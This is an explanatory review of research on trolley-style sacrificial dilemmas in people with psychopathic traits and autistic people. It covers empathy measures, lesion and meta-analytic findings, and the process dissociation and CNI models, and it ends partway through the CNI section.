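# Sacrificial moral dilemmas in psychopathy and autism, and what the answers show about moral decision-making

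## What are sacrificial dilemmas, and why put them to people with reduced empathy?

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which harming one person would save a larger number. Philosophers devised the best-known examples in the 1960s and 1970s to test principles about killing and letting die. Since about 2000, psychologists have used them to study how people make moral judgements. Some of this research looks at people who respond to others' feelings in unusual ways, mainly people with psychopathic traits (callousness, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct) and autistic people. Researchers have reported that people with psychopathic traits, and some groups of autistic people, accept the sacrifice more often than others do. How to interpret this depends on what the dilemmas measure and on what "reduced empathy" means in each group, which differs a good deal between psychopathy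 and autism.

### The switch and footbridge cases

Most of the research uses two cases about a runaway trolley, or variations on them. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man. The only way to save the five is to push the man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Philippa Foot wrote about a runaway tram in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge in 1976.

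The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but people answer them differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the man, and in every country more people chose to divert than to push. In older studies, only a minority accepted pushing. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990.

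The cases differ in two ways. The man on the bridge dies as a means of saving the five, whereas the worker on the side track dies as a side effect, and the bystander has to use physical force on the man. A variant called the loop case helps to separate these features. The bystander again diverts the trolley, but the body of the worker on the side track stops it from reaching the five. In this case, 72% accepted the sacrifice. Force therefore seems to matter more than using someone as a means, although many people cannot decide whether the death in the loop case is intended or only foreseen. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster examined. Psychologists use the term personal dilemmas for cases like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and physical, and impersonal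 dilemmas for cases like the switch.

Saying yes can also harm a person's reputation. Awad and colleagues cite experiments in which people had less trust in those who endorsed the sacrifice and were less willing to choose them as partners. Someone who cares little about others' good opinion might therefore say yes more readily, whatever their own view of the sacrifice. This possibility matters when interpreting answers from people with psychopathic traits.

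### Why "sacrificial choice" and not "utilitarian judgement"

Most researchers call a yes answer "utilitarian" and a no answer "deontological", after two families of ethical theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. If nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian should push the man. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights limit what anyone may do, even to get a better result. On most such theories, using a man's body as a brake violates his rights however many people it saves.

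These labels describe the answers better than they describe the people who give them. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) points out that a utilitarian must think the push is required, because it has the best consequences. Yet when a questionnaire lets people choose between "required" and "permissible", those who accept the push almost always call it permissible. Wanting fewer people to die is also a much more modest aim than maximising wellbeing. Kahane predicted that hardly anyone would push the man to save just two people, and that acceptance would fall sharply if the push made many people happier instead of saving their lives. He knew of no experiment that had tested the second prediction.

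Someone might also accept the push for a reason that comes from neither theory, such as not being much troubled by a stranger's death. The term *sacrificial choice* means accepting the harm, whatever the motive.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed the most influential explanation of why people who would divert the trolley refuse to push. In the early 2000s, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such dilemmas. His dual-process theory holds that two kinds of mental process shape these judgments. One is quick, automatic and emotional, and it makes people recoil from harming someone directly. The other is slow and deliberate, and it weighs harms against benefits. According to the theory, the emotional reaction is faint in the switch case, so people decide by the number of lives. In the footbridge case it is strong, and people who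 accept the push have had to override it by reasoning.

Kahane distinguishes two claims that are often confused here, one about speed and effort and the other about emotion. Evidence for one need not support the other. For example, a native speaker senses automatically that a sentence is ungrammatical, without any emotion being involved. Feeling torn between two bad options is emotional, but it comes only with effortful thought.

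If a strong feeling against harming makes people refuse, then people with weak emotional responses should make the sacrificial choice more often in personal dilemmas but answer impersonal ones like anyone else. If the feeling only follows a judgement that people have reached in some other way, weak emotional responses should make no difference in either kind of dilemma.

### The patients with frontal brain damage

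Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They studied six adults with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that is necessary for normal social emotion. The damage came from burst aneurysms in four cases and tumour surgery in two. The patients' intelligence was largely intact and they still knew the ordinary moral rules, but their bodies responded abnormally weakly to disturbing pictures. A clinician who did not know the hypotheses rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The study compared the patients with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

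Everyone judged 50 scenarios: 18 with no moral content, 11 impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 personal ones. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, patients' odds of accepting the proposed act were 2.81 times those of healthy participants and 3.30 times those of participants with other brain damage.

Koenigs and colleagues then divided up the personal scenarios. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison participants had agreed unanimously or very nearly so. The patients rejected every one of these acts too. The whole difference between the groups came from the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, where the odds ratios rose to 4.70 and 5.38. So the patients were not indifferent to harm in general. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that, without an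 emotional reaction to guide them, the patients relied on explicit rules against harming people and in favor of saving as many as possible. This would explain why they answered like everyone else when only the first rule applied.

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, criticised the scenarios themselves. They asked five professional moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option in fewer than half. Only eight of the 13 contested personal scenarios were pure cases of such a choice. In a reply printed with the criticism, Koenigs and colleagues re-analysed their data using the philosophers' classification. On the 15 scenarios that offered a utilitarian option, the patients chose it 71% of the time, against 51% for the healthy group and 49% for the group with other brain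 damage. On nine scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the patients accepted the act 6% of the time, about as often as the other two groups. The re-analysis answers the complaint about classification, but it included only six patients and cannot show why they chose as they did.

*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists further groups who accept the sacrifice more often in contested personal dilemmas, including people with traumatic injury to the frontal lobes and people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia. It also cites an experiment in which patients with ventromedial damage sweated less than usual while considering personal dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues had said that their own case lacked bodily measurements of this kind. Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, has the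 opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage made fewer sacrificial choices than controls and were more aroused while deciding.

Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage have other impairments besides a weak emotional response. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, they neglect other people's intentions and judge acts mainly by their outcomes. This could by itself lead them to choose the option with fewer deaths.

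### How the theory has fared

The claim about speed and effort has less support than the claim about emotion. If deliberate thought leads people to choose the sacrifice, they should choose it more often when made to think harder and less often when prevented from thinking. Researchers have tried to prevent deliberation by giving participants a pattern of dots to memorise, setting a time limit or keeping them short of sleep, and to encourage it by telling them to take their time.

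Across 68 such studies with 14,003 participants, the pooled effect is 0.06 standard deviations in the direction the theory predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057), which is tiny and just short of statistical significance. In studies that used only personal dilemmas, which should suit the theory best, the effect is 0.03. Small studies with contrary results also seem to be missing from the published record, and one standard correction for such gaps moves the estimate to −0.02. The theory gets some support from studies that checked whether their manipulation had worked and found that it had, which show a significant but still small effect of 0.11.

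These manipulations all change how much people think. They were not designed to change how much people feel about harming someone, so the poor result does not refute the prediction about weak emotional responses. Testing that prediction requires people who differ in how strongly they feel about causing harm, and patients with the right lesion are rare.

### Psychopathy and how researchers measure it

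Researchers had a much larger group to study in people with psychopathic traits. These people make the sacrificial choice somewhat more often, and the usual explanation is that they have by temperament the weakness that the patients acquired by injury. How good that explanation is depends partly on how researchers identify people with these traits.

The standard clinical measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, consults records and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30. The items fall into two groups, one covering interpersonal and emotional traits such as lying, grandiosity and lack of remorse, and the other covering an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Estimates of how many people have psychopathy range from about 1% to 4.5% of adults in general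 and from 10% to 35% of offenders.

The PCL-R takes a long time to administer, so many studies use questionnaires. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) follows the structure of the PCL-R. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale gives separate scores for primary psychopathy (callous and manipulative traits) and secondary psychopathy (impulsive and antisocial traits). These scales measure psychopathic traits as a matter of degree across the whole population, so a student with a high Levenson score may be far below the clinical threshold.

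### Empathy in psychopathy

Empathy has several parts, and a person can be weak in one and strong in another. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is responding emotionally to what they feel. This response can be empathic concern, which is sympathy for the person in need, or personal distress, which is being upset oneself at the sight of suffering.

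The largest meta-analysis of the subject supports the common view that psychopathy mainly affects the emotional part of empathy. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records with 142,692 participants. People higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. Groups defined by antisocial behaviour had the larger deficit in cognitive empathy instead. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) looked only at people without a clinical diagnosis and found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathic traits and affective empathy. These differences are moderate and the groups' scores overlap heavily, so "lacking empathy" overstates them.

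Across 42 studies, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tasks that involved working out other people's thoughts and feelings. The weakness was more marked for the interpersonal and emotional traits than for the impulsive and antisocial ones. These findings count against the popular picture of the psychopath as cold but gifted at reading minds.

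The link between psychopathy and low empathy also depends heavily on how psychopathy is measured. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, pooled studies that had used one particular empathy questionnaire. Primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale correlated at −0.49 with empathic concern. For the interpersonal and emotional factor of the PCL-R, the correlation was −0.02, although that estimate rests on six samples and is very imprecise. Some of the Levenson result may come from overlap between the questionnaires, since a person who agrees with callous statements on a psychopathy questionnaire will probably deny feeling sympathy on an empathy questionnaire.

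Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the PCL-R or a related checklist. Of the 1,672 effects reported, 89% were not statistically significant, and they conclude that there is little evidence of any empathy deficit in people who score high on the checklist. Counting non-significant results is a crude method, because small samples often miss a real but modest difference. But the high-powered studies had a larger share of null results than the low-powered ones, which lack of power cannot explain. Song and colleagues, however, found that the link with poorer mind-reading was no weaker when clinicians had done the scoring. For now, the case for reduced affective empathy is reasonably good for callous traits that people report in themselves, but disputed for the clinical category.

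It is also unclear whether people with reduced empathy are unable to feel concern for others, or can feel it but usually do not. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which researchers told 22 parolees to feel more concern while looking at pictures of people in pain. Activity then rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, both in the whole group and among those with high psychopathy scores. If that result holds up, a low score on an empathy questionnaire may reflect how much empathy a person usually feels more than how much he is able to feel.

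### Autism, alexithymia and the dispute about empathy

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, along with focused interests, a preference for routine and often unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. Clinicians diagnose it from a person's history and current behaviour. Questionnaires such as the Autism-Spectrum Quotient measure autistic traits in the general population, but a high score is not a diagnosis.

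Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, usually along with a habit of attending to outward events instead of feelings. Researchers mostly measure it with a 20-item questionnaire, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. It is common among autistic people, but many of them do not have it, and many non-autistic people do. It also has a modest link with psychopathy. Burghart and Mier report a correlation of 0.21, and on the Levenson scale the link is stronger for the impulsive side than for the callous side. Alexithymia turns out to matter for sacrificial dilemmas, so a study that compares autistic with non-autistic people without accounting for it may attribute its effect to autism.

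Psychologists long described autistic people as lacking empathy, largely because of tests of cognitive empathy, which many autistic people do find harder. Their affective empathy is often intact or even heightened, according to Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism*, a popular account of research comparing the two conditions. In his empathy imbalance hypothesis, the psychologist Adam Smith proposes that autistic people have less cognitive empathy than others and more affective empathy than they can comfortably manage. An autistic person may then turn away from a crying colleague because the distress is overwhelming, which can look like coldness.

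In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is himself autistic, objected to treating the difficulty as a property of autistic people. He called it a double empathy problem. Autistic and non-autistic people experience the world and express themselves differently, so each side misreads the other, but only the autistic side gets a diagnosis for it. This matters for the tests, because a task that asks people to name the feelings in photographs or films of non-autistic actors, and marks them against non-autistic people's answers, measures how well they read non-autistic people. There is a further objection to one of the most widely used tasks, which asks people to name a state of mind from a photograph of a pair of eyes. Song and colleagues note that some researchers regard it as a test of recognising emotions, not of understanding minds.

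Milton's argument applies less to the dilemmas themselves, because a page of text about a trolley involves no second person whose expressions the reader might misread. The answer depends instead on how strongly the reader reacts to the thought of pushing a man to his death, and the two groups ought to differ in that reaction. If psychopathy weakens it, Greene's theory predicts more sacrificial choices. If autistic people feel others' suffering as much as anyone does, or more, the theory gives no reason to expect more such choices from them, and on the empathy imbalance hypothesis they might even make fewer. The expectation changes for autistic people who also have alexithymia, because someone who cannot identify his own alarm may not be guided by it.

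## Do people with psychopathic traits make the sacrificial choice more often?

People with psychopathic traits make the sacrificial choice slightly more often on average, but results vary between studies more than chance would explain. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) lists three early studies that found a link and four that did not. Some of those four tested offenders and forensic patients, who have much more pronounced psychopathic traits than students. If weak emotion leads to sacrificial choices, the link should have been easiest to see in those groups.

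### Students

Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, reported the best-known positive result. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, most of which involved sacrificing one person to save five. The set included the switch and footbridge cases, a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, and villagers who could smother a crying baby to stay hidden from soldiers. The students marked how strongly they favoured or opposed each sacrifice, and rated their agreement with 30 statements adapted from the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, such as "I like to see fist-fights".

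Students with higher psychopathy scores tended to favour the sacrifices more (correlation 0.38). So did students who scored higher on questionnaires measuring Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people (0.35), or a sense that life has no meaning (0.21). Only the high scorers, a minority of the sample, favoured sacrifice across the set of dilemmas as a whole.

This result holds even when the badly chosen scenarios that Kahane and Shackel criticized are excluded. Their panel of philosophers had accepted seven of the 14 dilemmas as real choices between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option, and the correlation on those seven was still 0.30.

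Among the separate dilemmas, the three weakest correlations (0.06, 0.09 and 0.16) all came from cases where the decision-maker only has to flip a switch. The correlation for the footbridge case was 0.20. This fits Greene's theory, which predicts a larger effect where the harm is direct.

Whether the decision-maker is in danger fits the pattern about as well. In nine of the dilemmas, the decision-maker will also die if nobody acts. For example, a submarine captain who is running out of oxygen can shoot an injured crewman, and a hostage can execute a fellow hostage to free the rest of the group. The correlations in these nine cases ran from 0.21 to 0.37, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 in the five cases where the decision-maker is in no danger. Some of the high scorers may therefore have been more willing to kill to save themselves, which is different from being more willing to kill one stranger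 to save five others. Bartels and Pizarro did not report this comparison, and with 208 students it is hard to tell a correlation of 0.20 from one of 0.30.

### Offenders and forensic patients

Researchers in the Netherlands found no such difference among men from a forensic psychiatric hospital. They gave 21 dilemmas (seven impersonal and 14 personal) to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. The psychopathic men did seem to have blunted emotions, because their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise during a standard stress test, while those of the other two groups did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

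Fourteen men are too few to establish that there is no difference, because comparing 14 people with 35 can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, harming someone would benefit other people, and in eight of those the psychopathic men had the highest average acceptance of the three groups. In four of the eight, the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

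Glenn, Raine and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of people with high PCL-R scores who were not in prison. While judging the dilemmas, these people had less activity than others in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other negative emotions, and more in a frontal area involved in deliberate reasoning. But their answers did not differ from other people's, and Bartels and Pizarro cite the study among the failures to find a link. If that result is right, a person's emotional response can be weaker without changing their choice.

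Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed a difference by treating all psychopathic offenders alike. In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (2012), they compared psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety, psychopathic prisoners with high anxiety, and non-psychopathic prisoners. According to a summary by Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević in *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022), both psychopathic groups were more willing than the other prisoners to accept impersonal harms, but only the low-anxiety group was more willing to accept personal ones.

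The result for the low-anxious men fits Greene's theory if low anxiety is a sign of generally weak negative emotion. The theory does not explain why both psychopathic groups were more accepting of impersonal harms, which are supposed to provoke only a faint emotional reaction in anyone. The study had only 48 participants in three groups, so the contrast between the two kinds of psychopathic prisoner depends on the answers of very few men.

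A more recent Dutch study again found no difference between groups in how often they made the sacrificial choice. According to Dolan (2024), in *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, Rijnders and colleagues compared 24 psychopathic patients in maximum-security hospitals with 28 security guards and nurses from the same hospitals. None of the patients was taking antidepressants, antipsychotics or drugs that lower the sex drive, all of which might have affected earlier results. Among the staff, those with more psychopathic traits made more sacrificial choices, but only in the less emotional dilemmas.

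### The pooled estimate

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and making the sacrificial choice (p = 0.003), across 17 sets of results from sacrificial dilemmas.

If psychopathy scores were unrelated to willingness to sacrifice someone, then in random pairs of people, the one with the higher score would be the more willing 50% of the time. With a correlation of 0.16, the figure is about 55%, and with the 0.38 that Bartels and Pizarro found, it is about 62%. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55% of those in the upper half for psychopathy would accept the sacrifice, compared with 45% of those in the lower half. These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve. Guessing a person's answer from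 their psychopathy score alone would therefore be little more accurate than tossing a coin.

The correlations in individual samples varied widely around the average, from −0.33 to 0.38. In the two largest samples, of 534 and 404 people from the general population, they were 0.30 and 0.03, a gap too wide to put down to chance. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) used the same measure, the Levenson scale, in four samples and found correlations of 0.29, 0.22, −0.05 and −0.33.

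Marshall and colleagues divided the results by type of dilemma and by psychopathy measure to see where the differences came from. A study can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Results included | Number | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Total score over personal and impersonal dilemmas | 7 | 0.26 |
| Impersonal dilemmas only | 7 | 0.09 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 11 | 0.06 |
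| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | 4 | 0.30 |
| Levenson scale | 8 | 0.06 |
| PCL-R | 2 | 0.19 |

The correlation for total scores is far higher than the correlation for either personal or impersonal dilemmas. This is odd because the total combines the two, so one would expect the correlations to be fairly close. A longer set of dilemmas measures a person's tendency more reliably, which would raise the correlation somewhat. But the rows also draw on different studies, and those that reported only a total may have had stronger results for other reasons. The table is therefore not good evidence that psychopathy matters for dilemmas in general but not for personal ones.

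The table also does not support Greene's prediction of a larger effect in personal dilemmas. The estimates for personal and impersonal dilemmas are nearly the same, but both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.18 for personal dilemmas and from 0.00 to 0.18 for impersonal ones. Results on personal dilemmas also varied the most, and 88% of the variation between them was beyond what sampling error would produce.

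Researchers may have left weak results unpublished, in which case even 0.16 would be too high. Marshall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). These averages cover every moral judgement task in the meta-analysis, including tests in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which score the reasons people find important rather than the choices they make. Only two of the seven unpublished samples answered sacrificial dilemmas, and their correlations were 0.04 and 0.14. Both are below the 0.16 average, but two samples are too few to show how large the bias is. A standard statistical test for missing studies, applied to the published results, found no sign of a problem.

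No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced this one, but individual studies since 2016 broadly agree with it. The most informative is a survey of 869 people in China, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, which found a correlation of 0.12 with answers to standard dilemmas. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.19, which is compatible with Marshall and colleagues' average but hard to reconcile with a correlation as high as 0.38. PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding* describes a re-examination by Paruzel-Czachura and Farny, who also found that people with higher psychopathy scores made the sacrificial choice more often. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, calls the link "well-replicated", which is fair for its direction in the general population but not for the studies of offenders.

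### Differences between the components of psychopathy

Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis found similar, non-significant average correlations between dilemma answers and three components of psychopathy: 0.13 for meanness, 0.11 for boldness and 0.08 for lack of restraint. Separate correlations are useful because a total score could hide a strong link with one component. If weak feeling leads people to accept the sacrifice, that component would most likely be meanness, the callous component.

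Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, looked for such a difference in a single sample of 191 students, whose results the meta-analysis already includes. They expected more sacrificial choices from students who were coldhearted and from those who were socially bold and immune to stress, but found neither pattern. Of the ten correlations they calculated between five components of psychopathy and two kinds of dilemma, only one was statistically significant, a correlation of 0.15 between the impulsive side of the Levenson scale and personal dilemmas. With ten tests, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

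Other student samples have given different results. PsyPost's *How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others* reports on 238 university students in Turkey who judged ten personal and ten impersonal dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially those of primary psychopathy, accepted more of the personal harms but not more of the impersonal ones, as Greene's theory predicts. In the Chinese survey, by contrast, primary and secondary psychopathy correlated almost equally with the answers (0.09 and 0.11). The two kinds of psychopathy may lead to the same answer through different processes. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, a study of undergraduates, links both to a weaker rejection of harm, but in secondary psychopathy alexithymia mediates the link.

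Among offenders, two components of psychopathy have been related to sacrificial judgments in opposite directions. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) gave 22 personal dilemmas to 60 male offenders in Germany, half of whom scored 25 or more on the PCL-R. They analysed the 15 dilemmas that most of the men had found at least slightly difficult. The men rated, from 0 to 7, how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to carry it out. Their total PCL-R scores did not correlate significantly with either rating.

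The researchers then entered the four components of the PCL-R into one statistical model to estimate the contribution of each while holding the others constant. Men who scored higher on charm, grandiosity and manipulation said they would be more likely to make the sacrifice (standardised coefficient 0.29, p = 0.048). Men who scored higher on shallow emotion, callousness and lack of remorse said they would be less likely to (−0.44, p = 0.003), and they also found it less acceptable (−0.48, p = 0.001). A theory that attributes the sacrificial choice to weak emotion predicts the opposite for this second group of traits.

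There are reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The manipulative and callous components correlated at 0.64, and the manipulative component on its own had almost no correlation with the men's choices (0.05 at most). Its effect appears only when the model controls for callousness, and few of the 60 men can have been high on one and low on the other. The procedure was also unusual. In two of the three blocks of dilemmas, the men saw an emotional face after each answer and had to guess either the sex of their victim or the emotion they had caused. In the block without faces, which was most like other studies, no component significantly predicted the answers.

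Impulsiveness could itself affect people's choices. Cacace and colleagues note that other researchers have linked it to sacrificial choices, and cite a study in which people who had drunk more alcohol were more willing to cause the death in the footbridge case. Some people with psychopathic traits may therefore accept the sacrifice out of recklessness more than coldness. But the most impulsive patients in Rijnders and colleagues' study made fewer sacrificial choices, particularly in personal dilemmas where the victim would otherwise have survived. According to Dolan, Rijnders thinks an impulsive person may find such an act "too hot" and reject it at once. Rijnders offered this explanation after the result was known, so it needs to be tested in a new sample.

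### Why the results conflict

The correlation does not seem to be merely a result of sex differences. Men score higher than women on psychopathy questionnaires and accept more sacrifices, which would produce some correlation in any group that includes both sexes. Bartels and Pizarro found both differences in their sample, but when they controlled for sex and for the wish to make a good impression, the coefficient for psychopathy was still 0.34, compared with the original correlation of 0.38. Across all the tasks in the meta-analysis, the proportion of men in a sample made no significant difference to the result.

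Bartels and Pizarro suggest that offenders may disguise their views. A patient in a secure hospital may fear that saying he would push the man will affect his treatment or release, while a student filling in an anonymous questionnaire has little reason to worry. Psychopathic people are also practised at telling others what they want to hear. This would explain why the link appears among students but not offenders.

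The evidence for this is thin. The researchers who tested the 14 psychopathic men tried to check for lying by asking how important it is to keep promises or not to steal, and the groups gave similar answers. But a man who wanted to seem normal would have given conventional answers to those questions too. The prisoners whom Koenigs and colleagues tested presumably had similar reasons for caution, yet the psychopathic ones still accepted more harm. Settling the point would require a study that varied whether offenders believed their answers were confidential.

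The choice of questionnaire looks more important. The average correlation was 0.30 in samples that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and 0.06 in those that used the Levenson scale. This difference is hard to square with the emotional explanation. Burghart and Mier found that primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale goes with markedly lower empathic concern, so if lack of concern for the victim led people to accept the sacrifice, this scale should predict it well. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, though. One of the eight Levenson samples is the outlier at −0.33, and the simple average of the other seven is about 0.13. Results also vary among the four samples that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, one of which gave only 0.03.

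Some sets of dilemmas are unreliable measures. In Marshall and colleagues' study of 191 students, a person's answer to one dilemma only weakly predicted their answer to the next. Reliability was 0.43 for the personal set and 0.34 for the impersonal set, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low reliability shrinks the correlations a study finds. If the true correlation between psychopathic traits and answers to the personal dilemmas were 0.20, the study would find about 0.13. Studies that use different selections of dilemmas will therefore get different results even when their participants are alike. If a selection puts the decision-maker's own life at stake, as most of Bartels and Pizarro's dilemmas did, the answers may also reflect selfishness.

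Small samples may be enough to explain why the offender studies conflict. A study needs about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, but the offender studies described here had between 48 and 72, including the comparison groups. A study with 60 participants would miss a correlation of that size more than three times out of four, and the few studies that did detect one would tend to overestimate it. The mix of null and striking results is therefore about what one would expect if the link were as weak among offenders as it is in everyone else, but it is also compatible with no link at all.

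## Do these choices show more concern for lives saved, or less objection to harm?

A person with psychopathic traits who agrees to push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five workers, or may not be much troubled by killing him. A standard dilemma cannot distinguish these explanations, because the choice that saves more people always breaks the rule against killing.

A general readiness to act can also produce a yes, because in almost every standard dilemma, saving more people requires action and respecting the rule requires none. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a version of the footbridge case in which the man is about to fall by accident, and his body will stop the trolley unless the bystander grabs his arm. A bystander whose respect for the man's life would keep them from pushing him has the same reason to grab him, while one who only prefers not to get involved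 will let him fall. In the ordinary footbridge case, both would refuse to push him.

Researchers have therefore added cases in which these motives lead to different answers, and they estimate the strength of each motive from the pattern.

### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, to study moral dilemmas. It uses pairs of cases in which the harm stays the same but the benefit changes. For example, a police officer may consider torturing a suspect to find abducted children who will otherwise die of dehydration in one case, and to find stolen paintings in the other. Someone who judges by outcomes accepts the torture only to find the children, while someone who rejects harm whatever it achieves refuses in both cases.

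Let U be the probability that outcomes settle a person's answer, and let D be the probability that the person rejects the harm when outcomes have not settled it. The chance of rejecting the harm is then:

- (1 − U) × D when the harm brings a net benefit
- U + (1 − U) × D when the harm brings no net benefit

U is therefore the difference between the two rejection rates, and D is the rejection rate for beneficial harm divided by 1 − U. If a person rejects 50% of the beneficial harms and 80% of the others, U is 0.30 and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or 0.71.

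In an online experiment published in 2017, Gawronski's group screened 504 people with the Levenson scale for primary psychopathy, invited back the highest and lowest quarters, and analysed the answers of 198 of them. The group averages reported in Liu and Liao's *Psychopathy and Moral Decision Making* (2021) imply that high scorers accepted harm that brought a net benefit 55% of the time and low scorers 46%, which is the familiar result. But high scorers also accepted harm that brought no net benefit 42% of the time, compared with 19% for low scorers.

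With these figures, the equations give the high scorers a U of 0.13 and a D of 0.52, and the low scorers a U of 0.27 and a D of 0.74. The high scorers were less influenced by outcomes, and they accepted more sacrifices only because they rejected harm much less. In a companion experiment with 184 people and the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the differences were in the same direction but smaller (0.21 for high scorers against 0.25 for low scorers on U, and 0.59 against 0.68 on D). Comparing only the top and bottom quarters also makes the differences look larger than they are among people in general.

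In 2018, Conway and colleagues also traced the link to a weaker rejection of harm, as did the study of undergraduates mentioned earlier. But in every process dissociation case, the choice is whether to carry out a harmful action, so a person who dislikes acting will score high on D even if they have no objection to harm.

### The CNI model

Gawronski's group designed the CNI model to remove this ambiguity. It adds cases where a person has to act to prevent harm, so each dilemma comes in four versions. In one dilemma, the director of a hospital in a developing country has to decide about a foreign student who has a rare virus and a weak immune system.

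| Version | What the director can do | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Give the student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus that is deadly to children and old people | p1 = C + R |
| Needless harm | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | p2 = R |
| Easy rescue | Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | p3 = C + (1 − C)N + R |
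| Costly rescue | Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | p4 = (1 − C)N + R |

The norm against killing forbids giving her the drug, and the norm of saving life requires taking her home for treatment. Acting does more good than harm in the sacrifice and the easy rescue, but more harm than good in the needless harm and the costly rescue.

The formulas come from a simple sequence. With probability C, the consequences settle the answer, and the person acts only if the benefits are larger. If the consequences do not settle it, then with probability N the norm does, and the person acts only if the norm prescribes it. If neither of them settles it, the person falls back on a general preference, doing nothing with probability I and acting with probability 1 − I. R is the chance of getting to this last step and then acting:

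R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

C measures sensitivity to consequences, N sensitivity to moral norms, and I the general preference for inaction. An I of 0.5 means no preference between acting and not acting. Researchers observe how often people act in each version and find the values of C, N and I that best reproduce those rates.

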